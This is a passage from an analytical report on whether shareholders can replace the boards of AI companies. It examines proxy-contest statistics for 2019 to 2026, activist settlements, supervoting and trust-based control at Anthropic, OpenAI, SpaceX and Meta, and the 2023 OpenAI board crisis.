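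Bebchuk attributes the shortage of contests to high costs, classified boards and shareholders' uncertainty about the challenger. A challenger often can't tell shareholders who would replace the current chief executive, because the best candidates usually have jobs elsewhere and don't want their employers to read about their plans. When the investment firm Red Zone took on the amusement park company Six Flags, it paid an experienced executive a $5.5 million signing bonus to join its slate. A challenger at an AI company would have the same difficulty, since many of the people qualified to run the company work for its rivals.

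### The 205 campaigns and 76 seats of 2019

To support their claim that investors have limited power, Cihon, Schuett and Baum write in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* that activist investors launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats. They cite a review by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which Sawyer, Treviño and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Annual Review and Analysis of 2019 U.S. Shareholder Activism*.

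The 2019 figures cover only January to August. In the same months of 2018, activists launched 203 campaigns and won 113 seats. Sawyer and colleagues also report an average of 0.7 seats per campaign for 2019, but 76 seats divided by 205 campaigns is only 0.37. The average and the counts probably come from different data, so it is hard to know how many seats activists won.

Even a reliable seat count would not show that 37% of campaigns succeeded, because one campaign can win several seats and some campaigns don't seek any. Suppose ten activists launch campaigns. Eight want the company to sell a division, and four of them succeed. The other two nominate candidates, and one wins four seats while the other wins none. That is 0.4 seats per campaign, but half the activists who wanted seats won some, and half of all ten got what they wanted. If the activist who won four seats had won eight, the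 number of seats per campaign would have doubled, but the number of successful activists would have stayed the same.

Nearly half of the activist campaigns in the first half of 2019 concerned mergers, sales or break-ups, and only 23% of the campaigns announced by August had become proxy contests. An activist who started a campaign in July might win a board seat the following spring, after the count had closed. Other reviews, such as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2019 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2020), avoid this problem by counting seats in the year activists win them, but their totals then include some seats from campaigns that began the year before.

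Winning a seat is also much less than winning control of a board. The 76 seats could have come from 76 companies that each accepted one new director, or from a few companies where investors won control. Investors did win control of at least one company in 2019, the gas producer EQT, where the Rice brothers' slate became the first control slate in the United States to win with a universal proxy card.

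The 2019 figures are therefore weak evidence of how often shareholders replace a board. Bebchuk's older counts support Cihon, Schuett and Baum's claim much better.

### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

Settlements have remained the usual way for activists to win board seats since the universal proxy card became compulsory in 2022. *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism*, by Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues at the bank Barclays (2026), reports that American companies reached a record 52 settlements with activists in 2025. Activists launched a record 255 campaigns worldwide that year, 141 of them in the United States.

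Far fewer disputes reached a vote. The United States had eight such contests in the first half of 2025. Challengers won seats in four of them and took 38% of the seats they sought, according to *Shareholder Activism* (2025), a summary of Barclays data on DealLawyers.com. This 38% is a success rate, unlike the figure from 2019. It matches Bebchuk's 38% only by coincidence, since he counted contests and Barclays counted seats. The Barclays figure leaves out challengers who settled because the board expected to lose and those who withdrew because they expected to lose.

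Three sources together show the stages of board contests in 2026. The *2026 Proxy Season Review* from The Conference Board, a business research group, covers companies in the Russell 3000 share index. *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (Alsheimer, Ho and Shim, 2026) gives the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's count of campaigns. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) follows contests from nomination to outcome.

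| Stage | Number | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | About 3,000 | Russell 3000 index | The Conference Board |
| Activist campaigns | 84 | Companies worth at least $300 million, 1 January to 1 June | Alsheimer and colleagues |
| Contests with nominated candidates | 17 | Companies worth at least $250 million, to 1 June | EIN Presswire |
| Contests that reached a vote | 1 | The same 17 contests | EIN Presswire |
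| Seats won by vote | 1 | The same 17 contests | EIN Presswire |
| Board majorities changed by vote | 0 | The same 17 contests | EIN Presswire |

Only the last four rows describe the same group of contests. Dividing the 17 contests by the 84 campaigns, for example, would be wrong because the two sources cover different companies.

Only one contest went to a vote, at the supermarket chain Ingles Markets, where the investor Summer Road got its sole candidate elected. Six of the other contests settled, and the challenger received at least one seat in five of these. Challengers withdrew from three contests without gaining anything, one company rejected the nominations as invalid, and six contests were still pending on 1 June.

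The Conference Board counted 36 proxy contests at Russell 3000 companies through the end of June, compared with 46 in the first half of 2025 and 26 in the first half of 2024. Most annual meetings are over by then. The count includes every contest begun, whether or not it reached a vote. In 32 of the 36, the challenger wanted only some of the seats. The other four were for control of the board, which a challenger needs to replace the chief executive.

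Settlements produced nearly all the new directors. Activists won 45 seats in the first quarter of 2026, 41 of them through settlements, according to Barclays figures reported by EIN Presswire. Alsheimer and colleagues found a similar proportion, 24 of 25, over a longer period. Their total is probably lower mainly because they counted only seats from campaigns launched since January.

Counts of campaigns vary even more. Barclays (2026) found 136 worldwide in the first half of the year, 68 of them in the United States, while Bloomberg's *H1 2026 Global Activism Review* (2026) found 390. Sources also disagree about whether activism is rising or falling. Alsheimer and colleagues report 12% more campaigns than a year earlier, but the Conference Board reports a fall from 376 in the first half of 2024 to 95 in the first half of 2026.

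The Conference Board's total fell because it includes exempt solicitations (campaign letters that don't ask for proxies), which dropped from about 350 in 2024 (93% of its campaigns) to 58 in 2026 (61%). Investors sent fewer of these letters partly because the SEC's staff had begun objecting to voluntary notices. Proxy contests became more common over the same period, so directors had no less reason to fear an election.

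### The size of the companies

Large companies now attract more campaigns but very few contests. Alsheimer and colleagues found that large companies were targeted in about 19% of campaigns in early 2026, roughly double their share a year earlier. They conclude that size no longer keeps activists from approaching a company. But only two of the 36 proxy contests the Conference Board counted were at S&P 500 companies, compared with 13 of 46 in the first half of 2025.

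Investors target the largest companies even less often. Sawyer and colleagues found that companies worth more than $50 billion accounted for about 3% of campaigns in most years from 2014 to 2019. That is about eight of the roughly 270 campaigns a year, and perhaps two of those eight would have become proxy contests if campaigns at large companies led to contests at the usual rate. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are each worth many times $50 billion, so an investor who wanted to replace one of their boards would have almost no recent precedents.

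### Elections without a challenger

Most director elections are uncontested. In the first half of 2026, nominees received an average of just over 95% of the votes at Russell 3000 companies and 96.3% at S&P 500 companies, according to the *2026 Proxy Season Review*. These averages include the few nominees who faced opponents. The *2024 Proxy Season Review* (Smith, 2024) reports similar averages for the S&P 500, 95.8% in 2023 and 96.3% in 2024.

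Fifty directors in the Russell 3000, including six in the S&P 500, received less than half the votes in the first half of 2026. Directors who chaired the committee that chooses board members received the least support, but still averaged 90.9%. Since voting against an unopposed director does not put anyone better in the seat, 95% support does not mean that 95% of voters are satisfied.

A small protest vote can sometimes matter. In April 2026, 19% of votes went against BP's chair, Albert Manifold, after the company kept a climate proposal off the ballot. BP removed him about a month later (Giblin, 2026, *Wildest Campaigns of 2026*). But BP said it was concerned about governance standards, oversight and his conduct, so the vote may have had little to do with his removal.

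### Are contests rare because they fail or because boards give in?

Bebchuk thinks contests are rare because shareholders' power to replace directors is weak. He rejects the explanation that shareholders are content, since hundreds of companies had recently corrected their published earnings and many boards had ignored shareholder proposals that won a majority. He argues that some shareholders of the worst-performing companies must have wanted new directors, yet hardly anyone put up rival candidates.

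That argument is convincing for badly run companies, but less so for AI companies whose shares have risen for years, because most of their shareholders may well want the board to stay. This might be part of the reason contests are rare at the largest AI companies, apart from costs and defences.

Lipton and Savitt (2007), in *The Many Myths of Lucian Bebchuk*, accuse Bebchuk of ignoring "the overwhelming lessons of observed boardroom behavior". Lipton was a founder of the law firm that had told the SEC contests were regular events, and the firm is known for defending boards, so he had an interest in the answer. But he also has a serious argument on his side, because the firm's letter to the SEC had called a contest "a viable threat", and investors don't need to run a contest if the threat of one gets them what they want.

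Directors have personal reasons to avoid a contest. Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014), in *Shareholder Democracy in Play*, studied all proxy contests from 1996 to 2010, including those at companies with classified boards. These companies fix in advance which directors face election each year, so chance largely determined who had to run in a contest. Directors who were up for election lost 58% more of their seats on other companies' boards than colleagues who were not. A director who expects a contest to damage her career might prefer to offer the challenger a seat.

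Directors also leave when there is no contest. Using data from 2004 to 2012, Gow, Shin and Srinivasan (2016), in *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism*, found that directors were almost twice as likely to leave in the two years after an activist campaign, whether or not the activist ran candidates. Activists tend to choose companies in trouble, where some of these directors would have left anyway.

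The pressure may reach companies that no activist has approached. Zhang (2021), in *Directors' career concerns*, studied companies that shared a director with the target of a proxy contest. In the following year, these companies paid more to shareholders, held less spare cash and cut their chief executives' pay, compared with similar companies without that link. A director who has been through one contest presumably tries to avoid a second. These changes please investors who want money back, but they are not evidence that directors also become more careful about the harm their companies' products do.

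Activists can win important concessions without a vote or even a public dispute. At Fortune Brands, which makes household products, the investor Garden privately nominated a slate and demanded a new plan for choosing the next chief executive. The company soon dropped the successor it had already announced and gave a Garden employee a seat on the board, according to EIN Presswire. Almost half the American settlements in the first half of 2025 also followed private talks with no public campaign, so counts of contests leave out much of what activists achieve.

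Chief executives also lose their jobs after activist campaigns. Rossman and colleagues report that 32 American chief executives resigned in 2025 within a year of a campaign, more than in any previous year. Here too, some would have resigned without a campaign.

An earlier survey supports the view that boards give in. *Hedge Funds and Governance Targets* examined 130 American companies that hedge funds had targeted since 2002 and found that the funds had an "enviable record" of getting what they demanded. It suggests that the gap between owners and managers could narrow if such successes continued and spread, but adds that activists will take on more companies only where they have a clear financial incentive.

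### What Fos's study adds

*The Disciplinary Effects of Proxy Contests* (Fos, 2017) examines every proxy contest from 1994 to 2012 and measures how share prices reacted when challengers announced them. Shares rose an average of 6.5% more than normal market movements would predict. The gains were greatest when the challenger criticised the company's business strategy or argued that its shares were undervalued. Contests over governance or how the company financed itself did not raise the company's value.

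Investors evidently took these contests seriously, which is hard to explain if challengers were powerless. *Not all threats are taken equally*, a later study of proxy fights, notes that Fos also suggests companies outside the contests may see them as a warning.

But the result suggests that the threat of a contest is not always enough. If it had already made these boards do what shareholders wanted, a challenger's arrival should have added little to the share price. Investors apparently saw room for improvements worth 6.5% of the share price that the directors had not made. Challengers choose companies where they expect large gains, though, so the threat might still work well at other companies. Share prices around an announcement also reflect what investors expect, not what the new directors later achieve.

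A challenger who responded to AI risk by asking for a safety committee or a director with technical expertise would be running a contest over governance, the kind that did not raise values in Fos's sample. One who argued that rushed releases were driving away customers would be closer to running a contest over strategy, the kind that did. A single-issue contest is still possible. Smith describes one in 2024, over a company's treatment of its workers, as the first of its kind since universal proxy cards came into use. She suggests that others might copy its method of linking one issue to the company's finances and nominating independent experts on it.

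### When boards settle, and when they don't

Barclays reports that both proxy fights and settlements fell in the United States in the first half of 2026, after settlements had reached a record in 2025. Boards were therefore not avoiding elections they expected to lose by settling with more challengers. The number of seats activists won also fell, by 17% to 71. Alsheimer and colleagues found that only about 17% of campaigns had produced a seat by 1 June, down from about 27% a year earlier.

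That doesn't prove they had become harder to pressure, because demands for mergers, sales and break-ups rose from 19 campaigns to 39, and an activist who wants a company to sell itself may not care about a board seat. The 17% figure is therefore no better a measure of success than the 2019 figure for seats per campaign.

Settlements also give activists less than a victory would. The hedge fund Starboard thought the travel site Tripadvisor was adapting to AI too slowly and sought control of the company, but in March 2026 it settled for four new directors. Chip Wilson, who founded the clothing company Lululemon and owns about 8% of its shares, gave up his contest in May in return for two board seats. Universal proxy cards make the result of a vote harder to predict, which gives both sides a reason to compromise.

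Some disputes over AI may be hard to settle. Legal 500 observes that activists and boards can usually compromise over costs, but not over whether a company will survive the arrival of AI. Disagreements about safety could be of either kind. A board and a challenger might agree to three more months of testing, but if the challenger thinks the company should not build the model, adding a director won't resolve the dispute.

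### What neither explanation covers at very large companies

The weak-lever explanation fits the lack of contests at the largest companies. Elliott, one of the biggest activists, invested a record $19 billion in 18 campaigns in 2025, an average of about $1.1 billion each. An investment of that average size would buy less than 0.04% of a $3 trillion company and is far below the $5 billion position needed to break even in the earlier example.

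Boards of large companies go to great trouble to defeat challengers, as Disney's and Exxon's did. If the directors were as safe as the number of contests suggests, they overreacted badly. Perhaps they feared embarrassment and damage to their careers more than losing control. If so, even a weak challenger could have some influence, provided it was willing to go through with a contest.

Most of the evidence that boards give in early comes from companies small enough for an activist to buy a meaningful stake, and it is unclear whether directors of a trillion-dollar company feel the same pressure. If they did, some should occasionally misjudge a challenger and end up in a vote, or make concessions that outsiders could see. Very few such votes are on record. Boards may concede privately, but an investor could not tell whether a board quietly improved its safety testing out of fear or because management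 thought it wise.

A board's willingness to settle would not make AI safer if activists kept asking for things other than safety, as they mostly have in their campaigns over AI.

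## AI companies whose boards outside shareholders cannot replace

At several leading AI companies, outside shareholders cannot replace the board even if they all vote together. Founders with supervoting shares outvote all other shareholders at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. At Anthropic a trust chooses most of the directors, and at OpenAI a nonprofit foundation chooses all of them.

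### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Supervoting shares usually carry ten votes each. Suppose a founder owns 10 million of these shares and the public owns 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder then has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%, but owns only a tenth of the company.

More generally, let *f* be the founder's fraction of all the shares and *k* the number of votes each of them carries. If everyone else's shares have one vote, the founder's share of the votes is:

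k × f / (k × f + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has more than half the votes when they own more than 1 / (*k* + 1) of all shares. With ten votes per share, that is just over one-eleventh, or about 9.1%.

A founder can lose the majority by selling, because supervoting shares normally turn into ordinary ones when an outsider buys them. The company can also dilute the founder by issuing new shares:

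| Event | Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 52.6% |
| Company issues 20 million ordinary shares | 8.3% | 47.6% |
| Founder sells 2 million shares | 8% | 46.5% |
| Founder sells 9 million shares | 1% | 9.2% |

Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of Meta's votes. If all those votes came from ten-vote shares and nobody else owned shares of that class, he would need only 13.4% of the company's shares to hold them, and he could sell about a third of his stake before losing his majority. A founder who wants to sell more and keep control has a reason to change the share structure. In autumn 2026 a lawsuit in the Court of Chancery challenged a Meta recapitalisation that would preserve Zuckerberg's control, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

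Alphabet also has shares without votes, so it can pay employees in stock without diluting its founders' voting power. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have a narrow majority of the votes, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed about AI risk, outside shareholders could decide a board election.

SpaceX and Anthropic go further. SpaceX's supervoting shareholders elect most of the board no matter how few of the company's total votes they hold. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote. Under either arrangement, the founder in the table could sell 9 million shares and keep the same power over the board.

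Share structures that favour founders are becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. These figures are by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, and are cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

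### Eight companies compared

Outside shareholders could legally vote out a majority of the board at only three of these eight companies:

| Company | Who elects and removes the board's majority | Outside holders' share of the votes | What would end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | At most about 45% of the general vote, and none for the trust's four seats | The trust's share has no expiry date. The founders' share ends if fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it for 90 days |
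| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | None for directors | The Foundation giving up a power that its agreement with California preserves |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 18% | Musk losing his majority of the supervoting shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 39% | Zuckerberg selling roughly a third of his shares, under the existing structure |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, voting together | About 47% | The founders disagreeing or selling enough shares |
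| Microsoft | All shareholders: contest legally possible | Over 99% | Nothing to end |
| Amazon | All shareholders: contest legally possible | About 90% | Nothing to end |
| Nvidia | All shareholders: contest legally possible | About 95% | Nothing to end |

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no supervoting shares, and each elects its whole board every year. Microsoft's directors and executives together own less than 1% of the company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, owns less than 5%, and Jeff Bezos has roughly a tenth of Amazon's votes. If Bezos supported Amazon's board and every other shareholder voted, a challenger would need about 56% of the remaining votes to replace it. That would be difficult but not impossible, given how large investors usually vote.

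### SpaceX

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public bought, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Class B holders elect a majority of the directors, and the two classes vote together to elect the rest.

Musk was due to hold about 82% of all the votes after the offering, nearly all of them from Class B shares, so he would control both director elections. If he later sold enough stock to lose his overall majority, he could still elect most of the directors as long as he held most of the Class B votes. Only Musk, his family and certain entities can receive Class B shares, according to Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk's control and curbs shareholder rights*.

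Another clause limits the board's power over Musk. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes a passage under which he can be removed as director, chair and chief executive only if holders of a majority of the Class B votes agree. SpaceX's directors would need Musk's own consent to dismiss him, even if they thought he was releasing dangerous models.

SpaceX shareholders can't easily go to court instead. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. Delaware lets a shareholder with a single share bring one, but SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding for these suits. SpaceX requires 3%, which at a company worth $1 trillion is $30 billion of stock, more than Elliott invested in all its campaigns in 2025.

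The bylaws also make shareholders give up jury trials and class actions. Investors therefore can't combine their claims in one lawsuit, and someone who lost $5,000 is unlikely to pay a lawyer to sue alone.

Accounts differ on where SpaceX investors must take their claims. National Law Review describes arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court, as mandatory for claims under federal securities law. According to the more detailed account in Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026), the bylaws send most disputes first to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback. In both cases, shareholders have few ways to hold the board accountable if they think it has mishandled AI risk.

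### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Two shares with no claim on profits determine who sits on Anthropic's board. The company listed on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of these shares, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 it had four: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

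The seven co-founders hold the other share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. Class F carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Anthropic can't dilute that vote by issuing new stock. The Class A shares that the public buys carry the other 49.9%. Anthropic told investors in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

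Outside investors don't have the full 49.9%, because the founders own Class A shares too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders own about a tenth of the company. That leaves outside holders with at most about 45% of the general vote.

If a challenger ran candidates for the three founder-controlled seats and every outside shareholder supported them, the founders could still outvote those shareholders. Even if the challenger won the seats, the trust's four directors would still be a majority of the board.

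Outside shareholders could elect these three directors if the founders could not agree on how to vote. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A candidate with 60% of the Class A votes would then also receive 60% of the founders' 50.1% and win.

The Class F share ends if Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic would then get a classified board. Investors would have more influence over the seats outside the trust's control, but would have to wait longer to use it. They still couldn't replace the board's majority, because the trust's share has no expiry date.

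Investors could not replace Anthropic's board by first replacing Amazon's, because Amazon and Google own Anthropic stock mainly as Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

### How much power the trust has

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would need its four directors to do so, and if they refused, it could replace them and try again. Shareholders at an ordinary company take the same indirect route, but the trustees don't need to win over millions of voters.

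Vacancies can weaken this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the board in early October. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, which left three trust directors and three others. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break most ties, so he and the other two non-trust directors could have outvoted the trust's directors. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

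The trust may also be easier to overrule than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees have their own class of shares, Class E, with votes on a few special matters. In October, loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders override the trust, and guessed that the trust's own agreement, then unpublished, contained such a provision.

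Anthropic's founders gained their voting control late. When the company set up the trust in 2023, the trust was due to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and then three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Legal 500 notes that the first draft of the prospectus still had no founders' share. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company wanted to protect the founders from outside shareholders' pressure.

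Anthropic is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, because the trust elects most of the board. This exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as profit. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and that public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

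This changes the answer in the earlier example, where a safety measure cost the company a net $70 million and saved outsiders $500 million. Directors of a public benefit corporation could adopt the measure because it benefits outsiders, without having to connect it to the company's own long-term interest.

However, the directors could reject the measure. The Delaware Code requires them to balance these interests but does not specify how much weight each should get, and it protects their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, which excludes people whose only stake is that a dangerous model could harm them. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

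Anthropic's trust and the founders' share prevent investors from electing directors who would give profit more weight. Public benefit status alone doesn't stop a proxy contest, so investors could elect such directors if Anthropic had only ordinary shares.

Investors have little experience with a public benefit corporation as large as Anthropic. The Standard puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, while Weinberg and Pau put the next-largest listed public benefit corporation, the software company Veeva, at about $40 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because of the company's legal duties.

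### OpenAI's Foundation

Investors cannot replace OpenAI's board, and this protection does not depend on supervoting shares. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns about 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every director. Investors and employees own most of the rest, but a fund that bought all of it could not choose any directors.

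The Foundation's power is part of a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee block the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds.

Many of the same people sit on both boards, so if the company's directors underestimated a risk, many of them would have to recognise their own mistake as directors of the Foundation. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, says of the people on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," though she thinks the memorandum protects the public better than earlier proposals did.

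OpenAI has kept some members of the OpenAI Foundation's board off the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Another is Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

In June 2026, Axios expected OpenAI to have published its own prospectus by the time Anthropic sold its shares. A stock market listing would let the public buy shares in OpenAI, but giving those shareholders a say over its directors would require changing the Foundation's rights.

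The Foundation has no shareholders. Its directors choose their successors, and state attorneys general supervise it as a charity. An outside investor who objected to its AI policy could complain to California's attorney general, as could any member of the public.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI's investors had even less formal power in November 2023, yet they helped reverse the board's decision to fire CEO Sam Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

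On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, and then OpenAI's other employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them owned equity in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion and would have lost much of that value if the staff had left. Venture capital investors also pressed for Altman's return.

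Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, while the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports two resignations among three directors, perhaps because it leaves out Sutskever, who had changed sides and signed the employees' letter.

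The directors had the legal right to insist on their decision, but doing so would have left them in charge of a company with hardly any staff. A shareholder vote would have taken months, but employees could act quickly because they had jobs available elsewhere, and investors shared the employees' interest in the share price.

This was not a clear test of whether a board can put safety ahead of profit. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the directors acted because trust had broken down, not over safety concerns. If the board had published convincing evidence of a dangerous model, it might have kept more of its employees' support, though their financial stake might still have led them to oppose it.

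This kind of pressure also works better for some goals than for others. In 2023, OpenAI's employees and investors wanted the chief executive back. Employees who thought a chief executive was reckless could also threaten to leave, but large investors would be less likely to support them if the recklessness was profitable.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. But Anthropic's trustees would face a similar difficulty if their directors dismissed Dario Amodei. The founders could leave together and take many employees with them, and Anthropic's rivals would gladly hire them. SpaceX's board can't dismiss Musk without his consent, so it doesn't face this difficulty.

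### What private investors can get by contract

Before a company lists its shares, investors can withhold money until it agrees to their terms. A large investor might negotiate a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, access to confidential information, or conditions on when it provides the money.

Anthropic's investors had some of these rights. Before the listing, holders of its voting preferred shares, the kind large private investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. According to loops, if Anthropic issued certain kinds of new stock without that director's approval, this triggered protections against dilution.

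An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate gave this director more power. For some matters, the company needed approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. The trust's directors could not have reached 61% with a bare majority, since four of seven is 57% and three of five is 60%, so they would have needed the support of the investors' director or another director. The agreement listing these matters was confidential, so it is unclear whether any of them concerned AI safety.

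Conditions on funding can be even more effective. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Few proxy contests could put $20 billion at stake. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, though it also had its own reasons to do so.

An investor who cared about AI risk could set similar conditions, for example by paying part of the money only after independent testers had examined the next model. But the company would probably look for a less demanding investor, and a successful AI company can easily find one. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had little need to accept conditions from any investor.

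Early investors' rights to a board seat tend to disappear when a company goes public. At Anthropic, the founders' share now carries the right to fill the seats that the trust doesn't, so early investors no longer appear to have a guaranteed director. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the new structure. Early investors may have thought it worth giving up their influence for shares they could sell on the stock exchange.

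### Should these boards be out of reach?

A board protected from shareholders can more easily adopt safety measures that cost the company money. In the earlier example, a challenger with a $1 billion stake could profit from reversing a decision to hold back a model. At Anthropic, a challenger could not profit this way with a stake of any size, because it would have no chance of winning a majority.

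Anthropic makes much the same case for its own structure. It explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit when decisions have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". It called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

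Investors who buy the shares know they won't be able to replace the board, and can pay less for them. Legal 500 calls this "the bargain" and advises founders to design their control before selling the first public share. Investors have often done well from it. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of shares outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control, so the difference doesn't show that founder control improves companies.

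Large investors have opposed these structures for years. When SpaceX was preparing to list, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other big shareholders, objected that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026). CII worries that nobody can correct a controlling founder who makes a serious mistake.

Meta illustrates the danger of a board that outside shareholders cannot replace. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to the Straits Times, Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg could outvote them, so he didn't need to take them seriously. If he had listened, Meta might have saved its shareholders a lot of money and protected many children.

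Ordinary shares might not have prevented this. Most outside investors at Meta have also voted against proposals about AI, and they might have kept the same directors while profits were growing. But a founder who needed their votes would have had more reason to find out what worried them.

At Anthropic, much depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the company's structure one of the most interesting experiments he has seen in corporate governance. He also calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped select the first ones. Mowshowitz, who is more critical, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in its prospectus.

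The founders also have financial interests. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, each would own Class A shares worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about $4 billion each. The trustees have no such stake, which makes them better placed to accept a costly delay. But since they choose their own successors, outside shareholders could not replace them if they became careless or too close to management.

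Even if investors accepted the bargain, it may not be good for anyone else. People who would suffer from a dangerous model didn't agree to the founders' control, and they wouldn't have a vote at a company with ordinary shares either. They depend on the board to take the risk seriously, so founder control makes them safer only if the founders are more careful than outside shareholders would be.

One possible compromise is a sunset clause, which ends special voting rights after a fixed number of years unless shareholders renew them. The Council of Institutional Investors favours a limit of seven years or less. This would protect a young company and eventually let investors remove founders who had made bad decisions. But at a company that expects its technology to become much more powerful, the special rights could end just as it faced its most expensive safety decisions. Anthropic's founders'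 share has no time limit. Mowshowitz expects it to last well beyond when Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI, so a seven-year limit might come too late to correct the founders' mistakes.

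## How management latitude results and what still limits it

Management has considerable freedom even without a controlling founder. Shareholders of Microsoft or Amazon could legally elect another board, but an investor has little reason to start a proxy contest unless the likely gain covers the cost. When it doesn't, management can depart from what shareholders want with little risk of losing control. The break-even condition for a contest gives a rough dollar estimate of how far management can depart, which is its latitude.

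### The loss that would justify a contest

Let *D* be the dollar value of the challenger's position, *p* its chance of success and *C* the cost of the campaign. If a new board would raise the company's value by a fraction *g*, the challenger breaks even when *g* reaches:

g\* = C / (p × D)

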